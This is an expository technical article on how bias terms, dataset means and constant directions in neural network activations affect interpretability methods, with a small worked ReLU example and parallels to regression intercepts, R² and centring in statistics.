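# Bias Terms and Constant Directions in Neural Network Interpretability

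## What bias terms, means and constant directions are

A neural network is a function built from layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A standard layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, so its output is σ(Wx + b). Training sets W and b. The vector b is the *bias term*, and it is the same for every input. The part Wx is a *linear map*, which sends the zero vector to zero. Adding b gives an *affine map*, which is a linear map plus a constant. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, the bias sets a threshold for each unit (one entry of the layer's output), because the unit outputs zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds the negative of its bias.

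Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes and how. It studies the network's *activations*. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at some layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of one). Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a transformer's activation as a running sum, called the residual stream. The sum starts as a vector that stands for the token, and every later component adds its output. These components are attention modules, which carry information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one token at a time. An MLP adds W2σ(W1h + b1) + b2, where h is the current activation. In a model that has these biases, every MLP therefore adds its b2 to the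 sum for every token, and b2 stays there unless a later component cancels it.

A *decomposition* rewrites an activation as a sum of simpler pieces. Barez and colleagues give the usual form as h ≈ α1φ1 + α2φ2 + …, where each φ is a direction that stays the same for all inputs and each α measures how strongly that direction is present on a given input. They reserve *feature* for a piece that corresponds to a concept and changes the model's behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. An *attribution* divides an output among the inputs or features that produced it.

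In an *ablation* experiment, the researcher replaces a component's value with a reference value, runs the rest of the network as before, and measures how much the output changes. The reference value usually comes from a run on an altered input, though some researchers use zero or the average activation. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism behind one task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating it to see whether the behaviour disappears, then ablating everything else instead to see whether the behaviour remains.

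All of this needs a point to measure from, and the activations of language models are seldom centred on zero, the natural choice. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, confirmed that activations are offset from the origin in a consistent direction in a range of open models, as earlier work had found in GPT-2 Small and BERT.

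### Four things that go by similar names

Papers use overlapping terms for this offset and several things that resemble it, and "bias" and "mean" can each refer to more than one of them. The four things to distinguish are a learned bias, the dataset mean, a feature that is always on, and the average that a common normalisation step subtracts from each activation.

A learned bias is a parameter, so anyone with the weights can read it without running the model. Model families differ in whether they have one. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a comparison of technical reports on open-weight models, Qwen2 departs from Llama by including biases in the query, key and value projections, the three matrices that prepare an attention module's inputs. A key in such a model is a matrix times the token's activation, plus a vector β that is the same for every token. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization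 for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) relies on this property to store keys in fewer bits. Its method subtracts β before rounding and adds it back afterwards, and needs no data to find β.

These biases can be large. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5 that *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) examines, the query bias is on average about 2.2 times as long as the part of the query that depends on the input. But a large bias doesn't necessarily have a large effect. In GPT-2, the key bias doesn't change the attention weights, because it adds the same amount to all of a given query's scores, and the softmax function that turns those scores into weights gives the same result when all the scores shift equally.

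The *dataset mean* is the average activation over a chosen set of inputs. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) stack the activations of many tokens as the rows of a matrix and average each column, giving one number per coordinate. They too subtract a constant before rounding, in their case to four bits, but they compute it from the data during training rather than storing it as a parameter. The same network will generally have different means over computer code and over encyclopaedia articles.

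Some papers use "bias" for things that are not bias terms in the sense of a learned parameter b. Cao and colleagues call their average a "mean bias". Jorgensen and colleagues write an activation as the sum of a behaviour-related part, noise and a "bias vector", which they estimate by averaging activations over a sample of training text. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) uses "bias vector" for a nearly fixed state that certain tokens reach inside the model.

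Activations have a *constant direction* if they take nearly the same non-zero value along it on all the inputs considered. A *constant feature* is part of an analyst's description of the activations. An analyst who lists the directions that make up an activation may include one whose strength is the same on every input, while another may leave it off the list and account for the same vector some other way. Unlike the strength of a feature that is present on every input in varying amounts, the strength of a constant feature can't help to tell inputs apart. The feature may still affect the output, for instance by holding a later unit above its threshold.

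The remaining average is the one inside LayerNorm, a step that many transformers apply before each component. LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates from every coordinate, then divides by the coordinates' standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, which is an ordinary bias term. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) shows that the coordinates add up to zero after the subtraction, so the vector is at right angles to the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes the subtraction as a projection that removes the activation's component along the all-ones vector.

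This is an average over coordinates within one token, whereas the dataset mean is an average over tokens within one coordinate. Two made-up activations, (6, −4) and (4, −6), show how far apart the operations can be:

- The dataset mean is (5, −5), and subtracting it leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The constant has gone and the difference between the inputs remains.
- The coordinate averages are 1 and −1, and subtracting those leaves (5, −5) both times. The difference has gone and the constant remains.

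A model with LayerNorm has therefore not necessarily centred its activations across a dataset. In practice, LayerNorm's mean subtraction often removes little. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the activations and the all-ones vector. The average angle was within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it was about 101 degrees, which corresponds to a component of roughly a fifth of the vector's length. The Llama models use RMSNorm, a variant without the subtraction, and their activations were still nearly at right angles to the all-ones vector. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction is dispensable. Their measurement does not limit the size of the dataset mean in directions perpendicular to the all-ones vector.

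Nor is the coordinate average a constant. Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Activation Functions*, trained a network to compress images and rebuild them, with 512 numbers at each location of the compressed image. They then replaced the 512 numbers at every location with their average and passed the result to the decoder. Early in training the decoder still produced a recognisable picture, with coarse structure, colour and texture. The coordinate average evidently varied from place to place and from image to image, and it carried content that a dataset mean, being one vector for all inputs, could not have carried. (Peng and colleagues call it the "activation bias component", which does not help.)

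### A large mean without any bias

A network with no bias parameters can still have a constant part in its activations. Suppose such a network has two units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has mean zero, but the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their mean is (½, ½). The two entries sum to 1 on both inputs, which makes (1, 1) a constant direction. The sum is constant only for these inputs and becomes 2 when x = 2, whereas a learned bias stays the same for every input.

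The nonlinearity creates an offset in large networks as well. If the weighted sum reaching a ReLU unit follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, the unit's average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, because ReLU sets the negative half of the curve to zero and leaves nothing to balance the positive half. Peng and colleagues estimated these averages in an untrained network whose layers they write without bias terms. They got 0.500 for the sigmoid function, 0.230 for ReLU, and 0.115 and 0.077 for GELU and Swish, two smoother relatives of ReLU. The next weight matrix W passes the offset on unless its weights happen to cancel it, because the average of Wa is W times the average of the activation vector a.

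Qwen3 dropped the query, key and value biases used in Qwen2, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). But when Cao and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the mean generally made up a growing share of the activations' size as training went on.

Networks without bias terms can still show behaviour that one would naturally attribute to a bias. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early phase of training in which a network gives nearly the same answer to every input, the average of the correct answers. In networks made only of linear layers, this phase depended on bias terms when the inputs were uncorrelated. But image-recognition networks without bias terms also went through it when trained on ordinary pictures of handwritten digits. The tendency disappeared when Rubruck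 and colleagues placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that pictures from different classes no longer overlapped. Ordinary digits have enough in common for their shared part to replace the missing bias.

A layer can also have a large bias and an average output of zero before the activation function. This happens when the bias equals minus W times the layer's average input, so that the weighted sum plus the bias averages exactly zero. We can therefore infer little about a network's means from its biases.

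### A unit small enough to check by hand

One example will serve from here on. It is a single unit with two inputs,

y = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4),

together with four equally likely inputs: (3, 0), (3, 2), (5, 0) and (5, 2).

| Input (x1, x2) | 2·x1 + x2 − 4 | Output y | Average of the two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (3, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (5, 0) | 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
| (5, 2) | 8 | 8 | 3.5 |
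| (0, 0), not one of the four | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The learned bias is −4. The dataset mean of the inputs is (4, 1). Adding (0, 0) to the dataset would change the mean to (3.2, 0.8) but leave the bias unchanged. The coordinate average, which LayerNorm would subtract, differs from input to input. The feature x1 is always on, since it is never zero on these inputs, but it is not constant because it is 3 on half of them and 5 on the other half.

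Each coordinate lies exactly 1 above or below its mean, and the two vary independently, so the covariance matrix is the identity, which keeps later arithmetic simple. The inputs therefore have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. No direction is constant even though the mean is more than four units from the origin, so a dataset can have a large mean without having a constant direction.

On all four inputs the weighted sum is above the threshold, so ReLU changes nothing and the unit computes the affine map 2·x1 + x2 − 4. The average output is 5, which is also the output at the average input. At the zero input the weighted sum is below the threshold, so the unit outputs 0, while the affine map would give −4. Using zero as the baseline therefore means comparing the data with a point where the unit doesn't follow the same formula.

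### The question

An analyst can subtract a constant part, write it as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, or list it as a feature that is always on. All three can describe the same function, so the analyst cannot tell from the network's outputs which is right. This is a special case of a wider problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the features current methods learn are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity.

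Current practice has no standard convention. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, the sum of features has no constant term, which amounts to measuring from zero. To measure how much of an activation a decomposition leaves unexplained, they divide the error by the squared distance from the mean. Their definition of ablation allows zero, the mean or a value from another run as the replacement. These may well be sensible choices for three different jobs, or habits that nobody has compared. It remains unclear which description of the constant part a method should use, and whether the answer depends on the method's purpose.

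## Three equivalent ways to write the constant part

All three descriptions of the constant part come from rewriting Wx + b, the sum that a layer computes before its nonlinear function acts.

### The three forms

To centre the layer, write x as (x − μ) + μ, where μ is the dataset mean, and multiply out:

Wx + b = W(x − μ) + (b + Wμ).

If the layer takes x − μ as input instead of x, the weights stay the same and the bias becomes b + Wμ. This new bias is also the layer's average output before the nonlinearity, because x − μ averages to zero. The example unit has weights (2, 1), bias −4 and mean input (4, 1), so its new bias is −4 + 8 + 1 = 5. If u = x − μ, the unit computes ReLU(2·u1 + u2 + 5). The four inputs become (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the outputs are still 2, 4, 6 and 8.

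Homogeneous coordinates append a 1 to the input, which turns the bias into one more column of weights:

```
| W  b |   | x |     | Wx + b |
| 0  1 | · | 1 |  =  |   1    |
```

The bottom row copies the 1 so the next layer can use it for its own bias. For the example unit, the rows are (2, 1, −4) and (0, 0, 1), which turn (3, 2, 1) into (4, 1). *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) uses this notation throughout, with no separate bias parameters. Explanation methods such as *OMENN* (2024) append the same column of ones.

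With the 1 in place, subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, −4), (0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1) takes (x1, x2, 1) to (x1 − 4, x2 − 1, 1). In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) give being able to subtract the mean this way as one reason for folding biases into the weights. Two affine layers with no nonlinearity between them also combine into one matrix, whose last column is W2b1 + b2. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) find that when a vector is passed backwards through the transposed matrix, its last coordinate accumulates the contributions of the biases.

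The remaining option is to list the constant among the features:

x = c·d0 + α1φ1 + α2φ2 + …,

where d0 is a direction of length 1 and c is the same on every input. If c·d0 is the mean, then in the example c = √17 ≈ 4.12 and d0 ≈ (0.97, 0.24), and the varying features are u1 and u2 along the two axes. The constant feature adds 9 to the unit's weighted sum on every input, and the bias still takes away 4.

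The appended 1 and the constant feature are both always on, but the appended coordinate lies outside the activation space, at right angles to every feature. The constant feature's direction, d0, lies inside the space, and in the example it is only 14 degrees from the x1 axis. Including d0 means using three directions to describe a two-dimensional input, so the strengths are no longer unique. Any other constant vector would work as well, with the varying features measured from it instead.

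### Moving a vector between activations and bias

Centring is one case of a more general freedom. Take any vector m, replace every activation x with x + m, and replace b with b − Wm. The layer then computes

W(x + m) + (b − Wm) = Wx + Wm + b − Wm = Wx + b,

and nothing after it changes. Centring is the case m = −μ. The proof needs only that the layer multiplies its input by W before anything nonlinear happens. It therefore holds for every activation function, and *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2013) extends it to recurrent and undirected networks.

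In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) applied the shift to a working classifier. They trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0 by correcting the first layer's biases. The two networks had the same weights, the same output for each image and the same gradients with respect to the pixels. Several attribution methods still produced different explanations for the two networks.

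In the example, moving the origin (the point from which inputs are measured) changes how the unit's average weighted sum divides between weights and bias:

| Inputs measured from | Average of the weighted inputs | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 | −4 | 5 |
| (4, 1), the mean | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The unit has no bias when its input is measured from (2, 0). *Hebbian-Descent* (2019) points out that a network can be rewritten with zero biases if its offsets can be chosen freely. If all the units in a layer must share one offset p, then p must satisfy Wp = −b, which may have no solution when the layer has more units than inputs.

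The function and the data determine the total of 5, but how much of it is "mean" and how much is "bias" depends on the origin, which is a convention. A trained network's parameters are stored in coordinates with a particular origin, and in those coordinates the learned bias is −4. But if the previous layer ends in an affine step, as a transformer's MLP does, and feeds only this unit, then adding m to that layer's bias and subtracting Wm from the unit's own bias changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour. This doesn't work if the previous layer ends in a ReLU, because changing a bias before the ReLU generally doesn't shift its output by the same amount on every input.

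*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for a general affine change of coordinates. If x becomes Ax + c, with A invertible, then W becomes WA⁻¹ and b becomes b − WA⁻¹c. When c = 0, b does not change. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) omits biases from most of its examples because they transform much like the other weights. That is reasonable for the rescalings it discusses, but under a pure shift (A = I), only the bias changes.

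Even the size of a bias means little without the unit's weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. The example unit could therefore have incoming weights (20, 10) and bias −40, with outgoing weights a tenth of their original size.

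When the activations have a constant direction, a unit's weights and bias can also change without changing the activations or the unit's output. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) considers a layer that reads the output of a softmax, whose entries always sum to 1. Adding a number t to all of a unit's weights therefore adds t to its weighted sum, and subtracting t from its bias cancels the change. The same is true of the earlier two-unit network with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The running example has no constant direction, so the four inputs and their weighted sums fully determine the weights (2, 1) and the bias −4.

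Chun calls the constant that such data carry into the next layer a "smuggled bias". He quantifies its redundancy with the explicit bias using the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective number of parameters. For a single layer with m outputs and an explicit bias, he proves that softmax inputs lower the coefficient by m/2. In an experiment where the predicted drop was 2.0, he measured 2.26. A layer without an explicit bias shows no drop, because nothing in it can offset the smuggled constant.

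### What the choice of form changes

Interpretability methods measure lengths and angles, rotate axes, penalise large or numerous features, and set values to zero. The results depend on where the analyst has put the constant, even though the function is the same.

Centring inputs or appending a 1 to them can change their lengths and the angles between them. For example, (3, 0) and (5, 2) have a cosine of 0.93. After centring, they become (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Appending a 1 to the originals instead gives a cosine of 0.92. Shifting all inputs by the same vector does not change the distances between them.

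Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows the same kind of problem for linear changes of coordinates, which leave zero where it is. He multiplied the hidden activations of a small digit classifier by an invertible matrix and applied the inverse in the next layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that all ten were the same.

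Cain discusses whitening as one remedy, which rescales the activations until they have equal size in every direction. But his formula uses the average of hhᵀ, where h is the activation, and this equals the covariance only if the mean is zero. In the example, it would shrink the data by a factor of about 4.2 along the direction of the mean and not at all perpendicular to it, although the inputs vary equally in both directions. The whitened coordinates, which were meant to solve the problem, therefore also depend on the choice of origin.

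**Rotations.** An analyst who rotates homogeneous coordinates to look for better axes can mix the constant with the real features. A 45-degree rotation replaces x1 and 1 with (x1 + 1)/√2 and (1 − x1)/√2. On the example's inputs, the first is 2.83 or 4.24 and the second is −1.41 or −2.83. Adjusting the weights to match can keep the function the same, but neither new axis is constant.

To keep the 1 in place, the matrix needs a bottom row of (0, …, 0, 1). Every column of a rotation matrix has length 1, so the other entries in the last column must be zero, and the rotation can only mix real features with one another. Bushnaq and colleagues impose this restriction by leaving the constant direction out when they rotate activations to make the interactions between layers sparser.

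**Penalties.** Many methods look for a description with few active features, or with a small sum of strengths. For the example's four inputs, the averages are:

| Description of an input | Non-zero entries | Sum of absolute strengths |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| x1, x2 and the appended 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| u1 and u2, with the mean free of charge | 2 | 2 |
| u1, u2 and the mean as a constant feature | 3 | 6.12 |

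Centring cuts the sum of strengths from 5 to 2 but raises the number of non-zero entries, because x2 is zero on half of the inputs while u2 never is. A method that counts active features would rank the original coordinates first, while one that adds up strengths would rank the centred ones first. The ranking also depends on whether the method includes the constant in its total.

A penalty on squared weights has the same problem. The weights (2, 1) contribute 5 to the penalty wherever the origin is. If the penalty also includes the bias column, the unit's total is 21 in its original coordinates, 30 after centring, and 5 when inputs are measured from (2, 0).

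**Setting to zero.** On the input (5, 2) the unit outputs 8. Setting x1 to zero gives an output of 0, while setting u1 to zero gives 6, because u1 = 0 means that x1 has its average value of 4. "Removing the constant" is more ambiguous still:

- Removing the constant feature leaves the input (1, 1), for which the weighted sum is −1 and the output 0.
- Setting the appended coordinate to zero removes the bias of −4, and the output is 12.
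- Doing the same after centring removes a bias of 5, and the output is 3.

In a deep network, zeroing the appended coordinate at one layer also deletes the bias of every later layer, because each layer gets its 1 from the previous layer. Bushnaq and colleagues see it as an advantage that a network with folded biases returns zero for a zero input. That zero input has a 0 where every real input has a 1, so it doesn't correspond to any input the original network could receive.

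The three forms can express the same functions, but gradient descent trains them differently. *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* makes this point about centred and uncentred networks: updating the parameters in one form and converting back gives a different result from updating them in the other. Suppose a training step on the input (5, 2) pushes the example unit's output up. In the original coordinates, the weights and bias change in proportion to (5, 2, 1). In centred coordinates, the input is (1, 1), so the weights and new bias change in proportion to (1, 1, 1). Converting back gives a change proportional to −4 in the original bias, so it falls instead of rising. For the same step size, the uncentred step raises the output ten times as much as the centred one.

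The size of the appended constant also affects training. If it is k instead of 1, the same bias requires a weight k times smaller, but gradient descent changes the bias k² times as fast. In the linear networks Rubruck and colleagues analysed, appending a 1 to the inputs strengthened the part of the network that learns the average answer, even when the bias started at zero. Two networks that compute the same function at the start can therefore differ after one training step. The same can happen when an analyst trains a decomposition of the activations.

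### Passing the constant through a nonlinearity

Homogeneous coordinates require each nonlinear function to map the constant 1 to 1. ReLU does this, since ReLU(1) = 1. GELU turns 1 into 0.84, and a second GELU turns that into 0.67, which would shrink the next bias by a third. *Backpropagation in matrix notation* (2017) lists the conditions under which a network without biases reproduces one with biases: every input ends in 1, every hidden layer's matrix has a last row of (0, …, 0, 1), and the last unit in each hidden layer applies no nonlinearity. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) achieves the same effect by defining the activation function to ignore the constant column. Strictly, any known non-zero constant would work, because the next bias column can be rescaled to match.

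Moving a bias forward past a ReLU is harder than carrying a 1 through it. A unit that is on outputs its weighted sum plus the bias, so the bias can move to the next layer, but a unit that is off outputs zero, which leaves no bias to move. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) removes hidden biases by moving them forward one layer at a time. It deletes the units with negative biases. It replaces each unit that has a positive bias with a pair that passes on the weighted sum alone, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and moves the bias to the next layer. This reproduces the network only near zero, where the sign of each bias determines whether its unit is on. That is enough for studying the maximum of several numbers, because the maximum scales with its inputs, so its values near zero determine it everywhere.

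In the example, a later layer could absorb the −4 for all four inputs, but not for the zero input.

### Networks that scale with their input

Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number a multiplies its output by a, which is generally not true of networks with biases. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, call functions that scale this way positive one-homogeneous. The property holds because W(ax) = a·Wx for any matrix W and ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for positive a, so the factor a passes through every layer to the output. A smooth function such as GELU does not scale this way, since GELU(2) is about 1.95 while twice GELU(1) is about 1.68.

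Without its bias, the example unit outputs 8 for (3, 2) and 16 for (6, 4), so doubling the input doubles the output. With the bias, it outputs 4 and 12. In homogeneous coordinates, the first input is (3, 2, 1). Doubling all three coordinates to (6, 4, 2) would double the output to 8, but doubling the real input gives (6, 4, 1) because the last coordinate is always 1.

Without biases, a ReLU network must output zero at the origin, and its output along any ray from the origin is a straight line, so it can't rise and then fall. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) concludes that such networks cannot approximate arbitrary functions, and that a network whose biases start at zero must change them during training to learn nearly any interesting target. Biases matter less far from the origin. For the input (300, 200), the example unit outputs 796, compared with 800 without the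 bias. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) accordingly treats layers with biases as "near-homogeneous".

Scaling the input and all the biases of a ReLU network by the same positive factor scales the output by that factor. Etmann and colleagues use a decomposition that follows from this: the output equals the input times its gradient, plus the biases times their gradients. For the example unit at (3, 2), the two parts are 8 and −4. In centred coordinates the same input is (−1, 1), and the parts are −1 and 5. Both pairs sum to the output, 4, but the bias's share depends on the choice of origin.

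### Normalisation layers

LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the biggest obstacle in transformers, because both divide an activation by a number computed from that same activation. A vector that is constant before the normalisation therefore varies from token to token after it. RMSNorm, for example, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which is 2.12, 2.55, 3.54 and 3.81 for the four example inputs. The constant part (4, 1) has a first coordinate of 4 on every input, but after the division this coordinate is 1.89 on (3, 0) and 1.05 on (5, 2).

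The freedom to shift activations also fails here. RMSNorm sends (3, 0) and (5, 0) to the same point, (1.41, 0), but keeps their centred versions, (−1, −1) and (1, −1), distinct. A bias in a later layer cannot undo that difference. An analyst may still centre the activations to study them, but must add the mean back before running the normalisation. In homogeneous coordinates, the root mean square must exclude the appended 1, and the division must leave it unchanged.

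Adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so a bias along the all-ones vector has no effect. Any other constant becomes token-dependent, because LayerNorm divides it by a number that varies by token. The centred coordinates sum to zero, so adding the same number to all of a next-layer unit's weights doesn't change that unit's output either. Chun proves that, for a single linear layer with m outputs and no bias, this redundancy lowers the local learning coefficient by m/2, and that RMSNorm does not lower it.

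Constants added after the division are easy to handle. If n is the normalised activation, γ the learned scale and β the learned shift, then the next layer computes W(γ⊙n + β) + b, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Wβ is the same for every token, so it merges into the bias b. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on transformer interpretability, therefore says that layer norm can merge into the neighbouring weights only "up to a variable scaling", in contrast to batch normalisation, which merges completely. The article also leaves out biases, because a model can do without them if it has "a dimension that is always one".

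Bushnaq and colleagues handled the variable scaling by splitting each LayerNorm into a step that computes the variance and a step that divides by it. They treated the variance as a separate feature and excluded it from their rotations. In GPT-2 Small, most connections through the normalisation were then one-to-one, but the variance connected to every feature. The strongest influence on the variance was a feature marking the first position in the text, where activations are unusually large. The same constant vector would therefore be much smaller after normalisation at the first token than at later ones.

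## What regression and factor analysis teach about intercepts

Problems with constants are much older than neural networks. Statisticians call the constant in a fitted equation its *intercept*, and they have studied how dropping it, moving it or giving it its own column affects the rest of the equation.

### A fit forced through the origin

Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs plus an intercept. It chooses the weights (the *slopes*) and the intercept to minimize the sum of squared errors. Suppose an analyst knows the example unit's four inputs and the four values it computes before ReLU (2, 4, 6 and 8), but not its parameters. Regression recovers the slopes (2, 1) and the intercept −4 exactly. If the analyst leaves out the intercept, regression gives slopes of about (1.11, 0.78) instead.

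The slopes fall because they compensate for the missing intercept of −4. In effect, the fit replaces the constant 1 with the weighted sum of the inputs that best approximates it. If C is the inputs' covariance matrix and μ their mean, the weights are (C + μμᵀ)⁻¹μ, which is (4, 1)/18 in the example. Multiplying by −4 gives the error in the slopes, (−0.89, −0.22). This error disappears if each input has mean zero.

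When the inputs have an exact constant direction, as softmax outputs do, a regression on them fits equally well with or without an intercept. Without an intercept, its slopes contain what Chun calls a smuggled bias.

Some regression lines should pass through the origin. Eisenhauer (2003), in *Regression through the Origin*, gives the example of predicting sugar cane harvests from the amount of farmland, since no land means no crop. But he warns that an outcome of zero at zero input is not enough to justify dropping the intercept. The data may lie far from the origin, and the point at zero may be a break in an otherwise straight line. The example unit has such a break at (0, 0), so its output of 0 there does not by itself justify omitting the intercept.

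Including an intercept doesn't guarantee finding the bias either. If the analyst adds (0, 0) to the four inputs and fits the unit's output after ReLU, the slopes are about (1.27, 0.82) and the intercept is −0.73, while the unit's bias is still −4. A regression intercept depends on the data, and here it equals the bias only when the unit is on for every input. Likewise, approximating a whole MLP with a fitted affine map gives a constant that depends on the inputs used for the fit.

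### What R² measures without an intercept

R² is the usual measure of how well a regression fits. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the total variation in the outcome. With an intercept, the total variation is the sum of squared distances from the mean outcome, so a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. For fits through the origin, some programs use squared distances from zero instead. Eisenhauer explains that they do this because, without an intercept, variation about zero still splits exactly into an explained part and an error part, while variation about the mean no longer does.

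The example's four weighted sums show how much this matters:

| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | R² about the mean | R² about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with an intercept | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit through the origin | 3.56 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 20 | 0 | 0.83 |

Always predicting 5 scores 0.83 about zero without using the inputs at all.

Eisenhauer found the same effect in 96 measurements of birds' eggs, predicting an egg's height from its width. With an intercept, R² was 0.984. Without one, Excel reported 0.982 and SPSS reported 0.996 for the same equation, so dropping the intercept seemed to worsen the fit in Excel and improve it in SPSS. The standard error, which doesn't depend on which total sum of squares a program uses, rose from 2.12 to 2.25, and Eisenhauer would keep the intercept. He would drop it from an equation that predicts the calories in 13 foods from their fat, protein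 and carbohydrate, where the intercept was not statistically distinguishable from zero and removing it lowered the standard error slightly.

The gap can be far wider. *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, a guide to the statistical software package kvr2, gives an example that forces a line through the origin on ten points with a strong downward trend. The line's R² is 0.93 when measured from zero and −8.2 when measured from the mean, so it predicts far worse than the mean would. The guide reports that Tarald Kvålseth distinguished eight existing formulas for R² in 1985 and generally preferred the one that measures from the mean.

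The R² of reconstructed activations also depends on whether it is measured from zero or from the mean. The example's inputs have an average squared length of 19, and the mean accounts for 17 of it. A reconstruction that returns the mean, (4, 1), for every input therefore explains 89% of the squared length but none of the variance. The explained-variance scores of sparse autoencoders have the same ambiguity. Measuring from the mean stops a reconstruction from scoring well just by reproducing the mean. But neither version of R² measures how much the errors would change the network's output, because a small error can push a later unit across its threshold while a larger one elsewhere has no effect.

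### Centring as regression on a column of ones

Regression with an intercept treats the constant as an extra input that always equals 1, which is the same device as homogeneous coordinates. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem connects this device to centring. Suppose a regression's inputs are split into two groups. The analyst can regress the outcome and the second group on the first group and keep the leftovers (the *residuals*). Regressing the outcome's residuals on the second group's residuals then gives the same slopes for the second group as the full regression.

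StatLect's *Partitioned regression* covers the case where the first group of regressors is only the column of ones. The best constant prediction of a variable is its mean, so the residuals from regressing on that column are deviations from the mean. A regression with an intercept therefore gives the same slopes as a regression without one on centred variables. The intercept is the average outcome minus the slopes times the average inputs, or 5 − (2·4 + 1·1) = −4 in the example.

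*The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) stresses that the theorem is pure linear algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose. It therefore applies to activations as well as to survey answers. The equivalence between fitting an intercept and centering the data also holds when the slopes are penalized, as long as the intercept is not.

Greene points out in *Econometrics I*, a set of lecture slides, that centring only the inputs is enough. In the example, regressing the raw outcomes on the centred inputs still gives weights of (2, 1). Regressing centred outcomes on raw inputs gives (0, 0.5), so x1, the input with the larger weight, appears to have no effect. Similarly, when fitting a linear map from one layer's activations to another's, centring only the target can do more damage than centring nothing.

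Greene also describes a regression on a German health survey with a separate constant for each of 7,293 families. By the same theorem, the analyst can subtract each family's mean instead of adding thousands of columns. This removes every variable that never changes within a family, however much it differs between families. Subtracting the dataset mean removes only what all documents share, while subtracting a separate mean for each document would also remove whatever stays fixed throughout that document, possibly including its language.

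### The dispute over centring in regressions with interactions

Two inputs *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The standard model adds a product term:

y = a0 + a1·x1 + a2·x2 + a3·x1·x2.

*Mean-Centering Does Not Alleviate Collinearity Problems in Moderated Multiple Regression Models* (Echambadi and Hess, 2007) proves that centring x1 and x2 before multiplying them does not make the estimates more precise. Many textbooks recommend centring for this purpose because the product often correlates strongly with x1 or x2. Writing each input as its mean plus a deviation and multiplying out leaves the product's coefficient, a3, unchanged and changes the coefficient of x1 from a1 to a1 + a3·m2, where m2 is the mean of x2. The fitted function, its errors and its R² stay the same.

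Centring changes the meaning of the coefficient on x1. Before centring, it is the slope of x1 when x2 is zero, and afterwards it is the slope when x2 is at its mean. Echambadi and Hess illustrate this with 10,203 consumer ratings of products that carry an established brand into a new market. The coefficient for how easily the new product could substitute for the old one was −0.047 before centring and 0.132 after. Its standard error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the two coefficients are different slopes, and both models estimate each slope with the same precision.

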